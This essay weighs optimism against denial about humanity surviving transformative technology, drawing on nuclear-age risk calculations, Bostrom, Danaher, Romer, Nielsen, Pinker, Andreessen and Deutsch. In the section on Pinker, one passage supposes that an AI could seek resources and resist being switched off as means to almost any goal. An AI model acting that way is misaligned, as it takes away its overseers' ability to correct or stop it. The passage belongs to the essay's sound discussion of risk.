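# Optimism and denial about humanity's survival through transformative technology

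## What separates optimism from denial

Optimism about humanity's long-run future is the view that people will come through the dangers ahead and end up living much better than they do now. Its modern form relies on technology such as better medicine, cheap energy and machines that take over hard work. The same growth of knowledge has produced thermonuclear weapons and may produce worse, so philosophers, economists and physicists have long argued over how confident to be that humanity will survive its inventions. Some optimists have considered these dangers and think people can deal with them, while others are confident because they ignore the dangers. The two groups can sound much alike.

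### Two calculations from the early nuclear age

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing trawler. The usual explanation for the higher yield is that the designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to turn into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and lithium-7 to be inert. But higher-energy neutrons make tritium from either isotope (Bates and Chadwick, 2024, *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest*), and a thermonuclear explosion produces many such neutrons.

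Eight years earlier, three physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, had reported on a much worse possibility, that a bomb could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse and the burning spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos had raised this possibility before the first atomic test. The three compared how fast the burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Fusing nitrogen heats the surrounding air, which could set off more fusion, but electrons in the hot air radiate energy away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. The burning spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. They found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*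 reprints. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce those, and even then a further loss of energy, from electrons to light, would have stopped the reaction.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares two predictions about nuclear weapons. Physicists correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The scientists behind the Castle Bravo test misjudged how the lithium in their bomb would react, and the explosion was much larger than they expected. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen. Both predictions came from outstanding scientists using theory to predict something nobody had tried, so someone who simply trusted the experts would have been right about the atmosphere and badly wrong about the bomb. Confidence in survival therefore has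 to rest on more than the quality of the people making the predictions.

Optimism and denial differ partly in how people handle what they don't know. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction nearly every time two nuclei met. If that assumption was wrong, the air was almost certainly safer than they claimed. The Bravo designers handled their own gap in knowledge by assuming that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, and an error there could only make the explosion bigger.

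Careful arguments still go wrong sometimes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning holds. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure. These inputs are illustrative, but a one-in-a-thousand flaw rate is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in top journals get.

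Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a middling estimate of risk, but when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. A second argument helps reduce that uncertainty if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Ord and colleagues also distinguish between flaws in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculation. By that division, Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, which left out a reaction. The nuclear theory was adequate, and the arithmetic may have been perfect.

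### Existential risk and expected value

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe could therefore leave people alive but permanently without the chance of anything much better. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, would not count, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom wrote of "radically transforming technologies" such as machine intelligence and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. The now common phrase "transformative technology" covers any technology powerful enough to change the condition of humanity as a whole, for good or ill.

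Bostrom calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, although the feared ignition of the atmosphere was impossible. In his sense, people face a risk if they cannot rule out a disaster with what they know when they have to decide, whatever physicists later discover.

The standard way to make decisions of this kind is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) applied this method to a particle collider at Brookhaven. One group of physicists had argued that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called this bound safe. With about six billion people alive, the bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. The real risk may have been far smaller,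 since the physicists had calculated an upper bound, not an estimate, but Kent argues that the bound by itself was much less comforting than they made it sound.

Kent also recounts a claim by Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With a little over two billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Good physics supported the decision to test, but Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive such a probability. The physicist Hans Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

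### How much a techno-optimist claims

The philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. In *Techno-Optimism*, he argues that the good has to outweigh the bad, so improvement alone is not enough. If life is very bad and everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, life has become better, but nobody has gained a reason for optimism. Optimists can differ over how far the good outweighs the bad, how certain that is, and how much technology contributes to it.

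| Form | How far good prevails | How certain this is | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

The rows are examples, and people can mix them. Someone may think a good future would be enormously better than the present but that humanity has only a modest chance of reaching it. Someone else may think the present is already good but fragile, and mainly want to protect it. Danaher builds the case for techno-optimism on four premises and concludes that the strong form is indefensible, but that a modest form, in which the outcome depends on human agency, may be defensible.

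In his table, optimism is largely a claim about what will happen and how probable it is. Optimism can also mean a commitment to work towards the good outcome, which Danaher calls a "can-do" attitude. A person can have either one without the other. The crew of a leaking boat may think their chances are poor and still bail as hard as they can, while passengers who are sure the boat will float may leave the bailing to others.

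Danaher considers an argument that if a good future is possible and human effort can make it more likely, perhaps people ought to stay optimistic, because optimism will spur the effort and so help to fulfil itself. This is a decent reason to make the effort, but a much weaker reason to believe that things will turn out well, and that belief may well reduce the effort. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes a related complaint about forecasting when advanced AI will arrive and how likely doom is. He regards this as a spectator's outlook, since people are collectively deciding the dates. His complaint is fair for people who act together, but a single person still needs a forecast of what everybody else will do.

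### Complacent, conditional, foolish, wise

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguishes complacent optimism from conditional optimism while discussing natural resources and climate change. Over two centuries, the quantities of resources that people extract each year rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet prices show no long-run tendency to increase. Romer argues that such progress still takes effort and only seems free because its benefits are so large by comparison. He compares complacent optimism to the mood of a child who expects presents to turn up, and conditional optimism to that of a child who wants a treehouse and sees that it will take wood, nails and some help from friends.

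The same price record can support either optimism or denial, depending on what a person thinks caused it. Romer says his optimism depends on policies that start modestly, grow over time, and steer innovation towards beneficial discoveries and away from harmful ones. For the climate, he proposes a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises on a schedule innovators can foresee. If governments do this, he expects an end to extreme poverty and much less damage to the natural world. Otherwise, innovators will keep finding cheaper ways to extract fossil fuel, which will make matters worse.

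Governments can often correct mistakes in climate policy, for example by raising a tax that they set too low. Bostrom points out that existential risks leave no room for trial and error, because nobody could learn from the first error. Conditional optimism about these risks therefore depends on people meeting the condition before anything has gone wrong, often for a danger they have never seen.

Nielsen's distinction addresses that harder case. He wrote the 2024 essay after years of doubt about whether to keep working in science at all, and its main worry is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He observes that many people in the public debate assume that anyone who takes existential risk seriously must be a pessimist, and that an optimist must deny the risk. Nielsen rejects both assumptions. He compares foolish optimism to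 a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. A wise optimist first understands the danger thoroughly, then works on it. His 2026 talk gives the inventors of asbestos, leaded gasoline and CFCs as examples of people who meant to help but caused harm because they lacked that understanding.

Nielsen calls the optimism of people who dismiss the risk foolish if the risk is real. The problem with this test is that no one can apply it until they know whether the risk is real, and by then it may be too late for the answer to be useful.

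### How to recognize denial

The phrase "reality-denying optimism", which is not an established term, describes confidence in a good outcome that would stay the same whatever the evidence of danger. The believer also does not say what the good outcome depends on. An observer can look for both signs without knowing how things will turn out.

A belief responds to evidence if the opposite news would have led the person to a different conclusion. Suppose a man takes every narrowly avoided disaster as proof that people cope, and every quiet decade as proof that the danger was imaginary. The news doesn't support his view, because nothing could count against it.

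Optimists can easily lose sight of the conditions their optimism depends on. Danaher quotes Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, on whether technology could solve climate change. Bezos listed what it would take, including determination, passion and strong goals, and then said "I'm sure we're going to do it." He gave no reason to think that people would meet those conditions. His remark is about as close to the strong row of Danaher's table as a short answer can get.

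A condition need not involve human effort, and nobody had to do anything to stop the atmosphere from igniting. Still, the confidence of 1946 depended on a specific claim, that hot air loses energy faster than fusing nitrogen supplies it, and better measurements could have counted against that claim. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and its experimental basis thin. A colleague who dismissed the worry without reading any of the calculation would have been in denial, even though he held the same true belief.

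Examining a warning and finding it weak is not denial either. In the case of superintelligence, Nielsen concedes that the usual kind of evidence is hard to supply. Any route to disaster that a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. A very convincing argument would probably lead people to avert the disaster, and those who can think of a workable route are reluctant to publish it. It is therefore reasonable for a sceptic to complain that he has seen no detailed case, and this becomes denial only if no case could move him. Those who are worried should also say what would change their minds, since a danger that nobody can describe is hard to rule out.

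Pessimists also fail the test when they assume that a problem has no solution because they do not see one now, which Nielsen calls "hubris in pessimism". They mistake the current limits of their knowledge for a fact about the world, as the Bravo designers did when they assumed lithium-7 was inert. Romer gives the example of the Club of Rome, which argued in the 1970s that the economic system was close to collapse because fossil fuel was running out. He thinks it got even the direction of the problem wrong, because the Earth has far too much fossil fuel, and he suspects that its advocates were too eager for a sense of urgency to notice. He also holds that pessimism tends to lead to apathy and denial while conditional optimism brings out the best in people, but he offers no data for this psychological claim.

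A purer case is a remark that Bostrom reports from John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy. Von Neumann is said to have been "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. The remark has no date, so no number of years without such a war could refute it, and it leaves nothing for anyone to do. His 1955 essay on whether humanity can survive technology, which Nielsen quotes at length, is far more cautious. He expects no cure-all and thinks it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. He thinks any safety lies in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and people can check whether they are making each one correctly.

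## What the record of progress shows, and how far it can be projected

The best evidence for optimism is that most people now live much longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. Historians estimate that around 1800 a newborn had a life expectancy of about 30 years, and more than four children in ten died before five. Worldwide life expectancy is now above 70, and fewer than one child in twenty dies so young. Most people in 1800 lived in extreme poverty, without enough income for basic needs, compared with about one in ten today. The early figures are reconstructed from patchy records, but no plausible correction would reverse changes this large.

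The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for progress in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Critics accused him of choosing favourable data. In his 2019 reply in Quillette, *Enlightenment Wars*, he wrote that he had begun with lifespan, prosperity and education, then added violence, state oppression, bigotry and happiness. He used complete public datasets and preferred measures that are hard to fudge, such as homicides and battle deaths. Setbacks like the AIDS epidemic in Africa remain visible in his data. He reported that a billion people had escaped extreme poverty in the previous 25 years and that the worldwide suicide rate had fallen by 38% since 1994. He noted that American writers who described a suicide epidemic had started their data in 1999, when the American rate was near a historic low.

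Pinker grants that nobody would claim the environment has improved over the past 250 years, and that many human gains have damaged it. He also rejects the idea of progress as a force that carries the world upwards. In his view, people make progress by solving problems, and their solutions create new problems. If so, whether progress continues depends on what the next problems are like, which a graph of past gains does not show.

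### The argument in four premises

Danaher offers a template for any argument that techno-optimism is the right view. It has four premises:

1. Facts: certain things are true of the world, or probably will be.
2. Values: certain standards decide whether the good prevails over the bad.
3. Evaluation: by those standards, the good probably prevails.
4. Technology: technology probably plays a key role in making this so.

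Pinker's case for optimism about the present combines the facts in his graphs with the values reflected in his list of measures. Danaher takes its conclusion to be that the good now prevails by a long way. A case for optimism about the future needs the same values, but with forecasts in place of present facts. The most ambitious forecasts come from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Many of them are gloomy about the present, because everyone still ages and dies, but they expect future technologies to bring much longer lives, greater intelligence and material abundance. Someone who agreed with Pinker about the present and with the transhumanists about the future would have a complete case for optimism.

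The evaluation premise needs more than the graphs provide, because they mostly show improvement, which is not enough for optimism in Danaher's sense.

Optimists differ on what deserves credit for past progress. Better farming reduced hunger, and better medicine reduced child deaths and infectious disease. Pinker regards these advances as the immediate causes of progress, and credits the Enlightenment's reason, science and humanism with making them possible. Matt Ridley and Andrew McAfee stress markets, which reward some innovations and weed out others, while Ramez Naam gives more weight to science and the free exchange of ideas.

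Some gains owe little to technology. Jing Jun of Tsinghua University, whom Pinker quotes on the fall in suicide, thinks women's greater independence saved many lives in China. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that norms and institutions explain almost all the variation in freedom of thought between periods and countries. Governments jailed Enlightenment thinkers when people still wrote with quill pens, and the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy and human rights. This is good evidence that surveillance technology does not produce tyranny by itself, but weaker evidence about what a tyrant could do with better tools, because the countries with the best tools have mostly been democracies. If institutions matter as much as Pinker thinks, forecasting continued progress largely requires forecasting how institutions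 will change.

### Five objections

One of the five critiques of the argument that Danaher considers is that people disagree about what makes a life good, so a critic may deny that higher incomes and more consumer goods are worth much. The usual reply, which Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm", is to choose many different values and show that life has improved by all of them. This answers a critic who values education over wealth, but not one who worries about catastrophe, because these measures describe how people live now, and all of them could improve while the risk of a sudden catastrophe increased.

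A subtler version of this objection is that people get used to each improvement and then want more. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that whole societies can adapt in this way. Danaher replies that this adaptation affects satisfaction and little else. A child who survives an infection is better off even if her parents take such recoveries for granted. The transhumanist David Pearce adds that technology could raise people's baseline mood, so that they would feel better than people do now even after getting used to the change.

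The sustainability critique is that progress uses up finite resources and will reverse when they run out. Optimists answer that producers are learning to do more with less. The first aluminium drinks cans, made in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and by 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams. Critics reply that total use matters, and on those figures aluminium use still rises if people buy more than about seven times as many cans. The critics Samuel Alexander and Jonathan Rutherford argue that total use has gone up for most resources, and carbon emissions trouble them most. Danaher replies that a good future may not require economic growth, that economies can switch materials when people have new ideas, and that there are more resources in space. The dispute has to be examined one resource at a time, and more data could settle much of it. In the very long run, physics implies that the universe will run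 out of usable energy, and Danaher finds only speculative answers, such as escaping into new universes.

Danaher largely accepts the insufficiency critique that technology alone cannot justify optimism, because people can invent destructive things too. He says a society needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn the chosen ones into physical things. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select ideas the majority prefers, scientists select ideas they can replicate, and regulators select ideas that fit the rules. None of these methods specifically selects ideas that help the good to prevail. The hydrogen bomb was selected because it worked and governments wanted it. Danaher concludes that any plausible techno-optimism depends on the right social institutions as well as the right machines.

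He considers the irrationality critique the most significant. Nobody can predict technology reliably more than a few years ahead. Michael Keary complains that climate modellers often assume smooth technological growth, although past growth came in bursts and sometimes depended on luck. Alexander Wilson goes further and compares future optimism to superstition. He argues that without reliable probabilities, optimists must be assuming that the future somehow rewards people for having the right attitude.

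Danaher replies that if life is already good, people may only need to keep society close to its present state, and that the lack of probabilities is just as much a problem for pessimists. He also defends a modest optimism based on what people can do together. Keeping society close to its present state is difficult, though, because new technology keeps changing it. And although optimists and pessimists may be equally ignorant, their mistakes are not equally serious, because people can drop unnecessary precautions later but may get no second chance after wrongly dismissing an existential risk.

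### Why a rising average says little about a rare ending

In an illustrative case, a society's prosperity grows by 2% in every year it survives, and its chance of ending for good is a constant 0.5% a year. Its chance of lasting *t* years is then 0.995ᵗ, and if it lasts that long, it will be 1.02ᵗ times as prosperous as it was at the start.

| Years | Prosperity if the society survives (start = 1) | Chance that it survives | Expected prosperity |
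|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 78% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 61% | 4.4 |
| 200 | 52 | 37% | 19 |
| 500 | about 20,000 | 8% | about 1,600 |

By year 139 the society is more likely to have ended than not. If it survives to year 200, a historian there will see two centuries of unbroken growth at 2% a year. A historian in a second society with the same growth and no risk would see the same record, so neither could tell from the growth rate which society they live in. Survival is only weak evidence that a society is safe, since the endangered one has more than a one in three chance of lasting two centuries.

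The last column multiplies prosperity by the chance of survival, and it grows by about 1.5% a year. Someone who averaged over all possible futures would therefore also see steady improvement, even as extinction became nearly certain, because the few surviving societies would be rich enough to outweigh the many that no longer exist.

People have recovered from wars and epidemics and counted the losses, so researchers can use past dips in life expectancy to estimate how often such disasters happen and how long recovery takes. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to measure. To estimate its probability, researchers have to study its possible causes, as Manhattan Project physicists did when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

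### Pinker on warnings of catastrophe

Pinker devotes a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* to existential threats. In an essay adapted from the book, he accepts that nobody can promise there will never be a cataclysm, and describes climate change and nuclear war as real threats that are far from solved. He wants people to treat them as solvable problems, and thinks a growing list of exotic dooms makes this harder.

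Pinker bases part of his case on the long record of failed predictions. Prophets have announced the end of the world since biblical times, and more recent forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted resources were also wrong. His main example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900, so experts warned that planes would crash and nuclear plants would melt down. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. When the date arrived, very little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had not prepared. Pinker concludes that people are vulnerable to delusions about technological doom, not that all warnings are false alarms.

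Countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug had few problems, which is good evidence that the warnings were exaggerated, although these countries may also have had fewer old programs to fail. But a US Senate report concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis. Critics of Pinker's chapter also point to justified warnings, such as those about the ozone layer, which led governments to agree the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the global problems that people have dealt with. A fair count of failed doom forecasts has to leave out those that failed because people acted on them.

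Even a long record of false warnings would not justify ignoring the next one. If one warning in fifty is correct, a person could easily hear dozens of false ones in a row and should still give the next a 2% chance, which is high for an event that would kill everyone. The record is also bound to be one-sided, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Failed forecasts are most useful for judging new forecasts that use the same reasoning. The predicted famines that never came are a good reason to doubt another forecast that ignores human invention, but they have little bearing on whether someone could engineer a deadly virus.

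Pinker also argues that false alarms do harm. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, he writes, and the American government used fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons to justify the 2003 invasion. Such serious harms are a good reason to check warnings carefully before acting on them. But politicians made those claims about an enemy, and critics of the chapter think it is unfair to group scientists' warnings with them.

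Another worry is that scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" will divert people's limited attention from real dangers. But people can ignore a danger if its probability is minuscule, whereas an unknown probability is a reason to find out more. Pinker argues that probability estimates for rare events in complex systems are little more than statements of personal confidence, which people tend to inflate because disasters are easy to imagine and gloomy commentators sound responsible. His critics cite an informal survey of experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Pinker has good grounds for distrusting that figure, but his argument gives equal reason to distrust confident claims that the risk is tiny.

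Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger of all, because people who believe humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim, so people must focus on looking after themselves and those they love. Pinker gives no figure for respondents who expected their way of life to last, so a reader cannot tell whether the pessimists were more likely to agree. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't show that they had given up on reducing the danger. In his 2019 reply, Pinker quotes a teacher whom the book had rescued from despair, while one critic reports that fear of extinction led him to work on the problem. There is little evidence on either side. Pinker accepts that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are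 real, so even strong evidence of fatalism would mainly affect how people should talk about danger.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different hazards. Pinker says technology has made this a uniquely safe era, because people can now track asteroids and might be able to deflect one. Critics accept this for natural hazards but worry mainly about the ones people create. Overall safety depends on both kinds, and Pinker's comparison covers only natural hazards, where safety has improved.

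Pinker is most dismissive about AI, and compares the fear that it could annihilate humanity to Y2K. In his view, people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which humans got from natural selection and a designed machine need not have. Another common fear is that a machine will pursue a badly chosen goal without caring about side effects. He thinks this requires designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. The usual reply to his point about domination is that a machine could seek resources and resist being switched off because both would help with almost any goal. As for testing, the Castle Bravo accident happened during a test. Pinker also relied on the narrow abilities of the AI systems of the time, and that part of his argument is out of date. His remedy for a malevolent, tamperproof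 computer is "Don't build one", which works only if every capable developer follows it.

Critics also faulted Pinker's scholarship. He quotes the writer Eric Zencey on the seductions of apocalyptic thinking, but Zencey told one critic that the quotation, though accurate, was completely out of context. Zencey had not meant to deny that the world faced an ecological apocalypse. A defender of the book replied that most of the alleged errors were disputes over quotations like this one, or differences of opinion. A complaint more important to the argument is that Pinker presents the dispute as one between optimists and pessimists, although many people who study existential risk are enthusiastic about technology, hope for an extraordinarily good future, and worry about losing it.

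None of this undermines his account of past progress, and his general position is more careful than his remarks about AI. He told Quillette's readers that progress does not mean people should stop worrying, and that how things turn out "depends entirely on what we do now."

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes a much stronger line in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. Fortune (2023) describes the 5,000-word manifesto as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, with a list of enemies at the end. Jones (2023) reports that Andreessen believes the population can "quite easily" reach 50 billion and then go far beyond that as people settle other planets, which he treats as inevitable. His position is close to the strong form in Danaher's table.

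Andreessen deals with catastrophic risk mainly by attacking the people who talk about it. He says society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management" (quoted by 404 Media). But a warning can be demoralizing and also correct, and the physicists who calculated whether they might ignite the atmosphere were managing a risk. He also complains that the myth of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator "haunts our nightmares" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*). Frankenstein and the Terminator are fictional, but Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, which killed people in two cities.

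His argument about AI has more substance. TechRadar quotes him as saying that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Delay can lead to deaths, and people who favour caution should count them. But the passage covers only the deaths that AI might prevent, not those it might cause, so it cannot show that faster development would save lives overall. AI could both prevent and cause pandemics if the same knowledge helps one person design a vaccine and another design a virus.

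Andreessen does attach a condition, that AI can save lives "if we let it", and the main danger he sees is that people will hold the technology back. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies and also calls himself a techno-optimist, argues for a different condition in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*. He says optimists have to recognize the risks and work on them, and should stop treating the people who point them out as enemies.

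## The argument that problems can be solved with enough knowledge

A society that has only been lucky can have the same growth record as a safe one, so some optimists argue from what people could in principle learn to do rather than from past trends. In *The Principle of Optimism*, part of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge", including disease, ageing and war. His optimism is mainly a way of explaining failure. When people try to improve something and fail, he says, it is because they "did not know enough, in time", not because a god thwarted them or they reached the limits of reason. He also expects progress to continue, as he told John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, but he treats that as a separate opinion.

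### What physics allows

Deutsch argues that if the laws of physics permit something, the only thing that can stop people from doing it is not knowing how. Earlier in the book he defends this by supposing that no technology could ever bring about some change the laws permit, however much people knew. That would be a testable regularity of nature. Its explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the change would be physically impossible after all.

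Illness is his main example. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health. So every disease has a possible cure, whether or not anyone ever finds it. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge making up someone's personality. He thinks ageing is the same type of problem as disease, complex by present standards but finite.

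Deutsch's argument needs two further premises. The first is that people can keep creating knowledge without reaching a fundamental limit, since a cure nobody could ever understand would be useless. He argues elsewhere in the book that human minds can in principle explain anything explicable, given enough memory and time, and that computers can supply more memory and speed. The second is that being unable to do what physics forbids is not necessarily an evil. For example, nobody can foresee future discoveries, but he thinks people can make progress without doing so.

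He extends the argument to morality and politics, where he believes people can also discover objective truths. Someone who doubts this could still accept his argument about disease, but the doubt matters more for war, because ending war probably requires people to agree about what they owe each other.

### Whether the knowledge arrives in time

Deutsch's principle is that there is a way to eliminate any evil unless physics forbids people to do it in the given time with the resources they have. Suppose astronomers spot a large asteroid a week before it hits. Physics permits people to deflect asteroids, but probably not in a week with the rockets that are ready. If the asteroid killed everyone, the principle would still be true, because people did not know enough in time. The principle alone is therefore no reason to expect survival.

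A simple model makes the gap clearer. Suppose that in each year people have a chance *s* of solving a dangerous problem and a chance *h* of being destroyed by it first. The chance that they ever solve it is

P(solved first) = *s* / (*s* + *h*).

If *s* is 2% and *h* is 1%, they have a two in three chance of succeeding. The danger makes their chance depend on how large *s* is compared with *h*. Without it, they would be certain to succeed eventually, even if *s* were tiny, and this is the sense in which every problem is soluble. Deutsch also says that problems are inevitable because knowledge will always be incomplete. If people face five such problems one after another, their chance of surviving them all is about 13%.

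He tells a story to illustrate why people should expect solutions they cannot yet imagine. A king sentences a prisoner to death, and the prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner tells a fellow prisoner that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. The prisoner might also escape, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each possibility is unlikely, but he needs only one. With fifty independent possibilities, each with a 2% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen.

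The same arithmetic applies to disasters. Fifty independent dangers, each with a 2% chance of destroying civilization, would together have a 64% chance of destroying it. The prisoner can ignore unforeseen dangers because he is already condemned and has almost nothing to lose. A civilization doing fairly well has a great deal to lose, and new ideas can harm it as well as save it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy failed to foresee a danger because the relevant knowledge was new, which is also why pessimists fail to foresee solutions.

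Deutsch is right that a problem can be hard and still likely to be solved. He cites John F. Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon, made when the project still needed alloys that nobody had invented. Deutsch says rational people could expect success without being able to calculate its probability. But the Moon project could also recover from its mistakes. After a fire during a ground test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and other astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

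Deutsch thinks the most important knowledge in a society's institutions is how to detect and eliminate errors. People can sometimes do this by calculation, as the Manhattan Project physicists did when they worked out, before the first atomic test, that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Castle Bravo designers, however, did not discover that lithium-7 would increase their bomb's yield until they set it off. An error that would kill everyone has to be caught by calculation or in a small, safe experiment, and Deutsch's argument does not guarantee that people will catch every such error that way.

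### The danger of standing still

Deutsch rejects "blind optimism", or proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen. He also rejects "blind pessimism", or avoiding everything not known to be safe, which he identifies with the precautionary principle. In a passage quoted in Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), he admits that nobody seriously advocates either as a universal policy, but says the assumptions behind both often creep into people's plans.

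He argues that precaution has dangers of its own. Past civilizations that failed were poor and had weak technology, so being cautious about innovation could not have saved them. People today may be just as badly equipped for some threat they have not noticed. Nobody can show that present knowledge and wealth are adequate, so even a cautious person has reason to want more of both. Alan Forrester, who writes Conjectures and Refutations, adds that existing knowledge may contain undiscovered mistakes large enough to destroy civilization, which would remain in place if progress stopped.

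This reply is convincing for natural dangers. Slower science doesn't keep asteroids or new diseases away, and it leaves people with fewer ways to respond. In the model above, doubling the speed of discovery from 2% to 4% while the danger stays at 1% raises the chance of success from 67% to 80%. The reply also works for harm already under way, since carbon dioxide already emitted will go on warming the planet even if people invent nothing more. Deutsch told Horgan that geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, is essential, and that cutting emissions should come third, after geoengineering and protecting people from the effects. The need for new knowledge is uncontroversial, although his ranking is contentious.

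Blanket precaution can be harmful in ordinary regulation too. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* compares a substance with a 90% chance of causing cancer to one with a 40% chance. A regulator who assumes both are dangerous until proven otherwise has no reason to replace the worse one. But the essay applies this example to replacing one substance with a similar one, and says caution is important for transformative technology.

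The reply fails when faster research also creates the danger. If the chance of a solution doubles from 2% to 4% a year and the chance of catastrophe doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of success stays at 67% and the result only comes sooner. If the danger grows faster than the ability to deal with it, the chance of success falls. Forrester's claim that mistakes can be arbitrarily large applies to new technologies as much as to old beliefs, so it gives no general reason to prefer innovation.

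Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the risk analyst Forrester criticizes, defends a narrower principle than the one Deutsch attacks. Taleb applies it to "ruin" problems, where a loss would be unrecoverable, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. In these cases he wants the people proposing an action to show that it is safe. One of his examples is genetically modified crops, which he thinks are riskier than traditional crops because they have not undergone a long period of evolutionary selection. Conjectures and Refutations answers that evolution does not limit harm either, since the Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population. This is a fair objection to trusting nature, and a good reason to learn how to manipulate genes. But it does not address Taleb's worry about unrecoverable losses, because Europe recovered from the Black Death.

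A deeper problem for Deutsch is that if people can do anything physics permits once they know how, they can also learn to destroy themselves, unless some law of physics forbids it. He told Horgan he worried most that people with evil ideologies could have weapons of mass destruction and that nobody had a plan to defend against them. He can describe the lack of a defence as missing knowledge, but the weapons exist because of knowledge that physicists gained.

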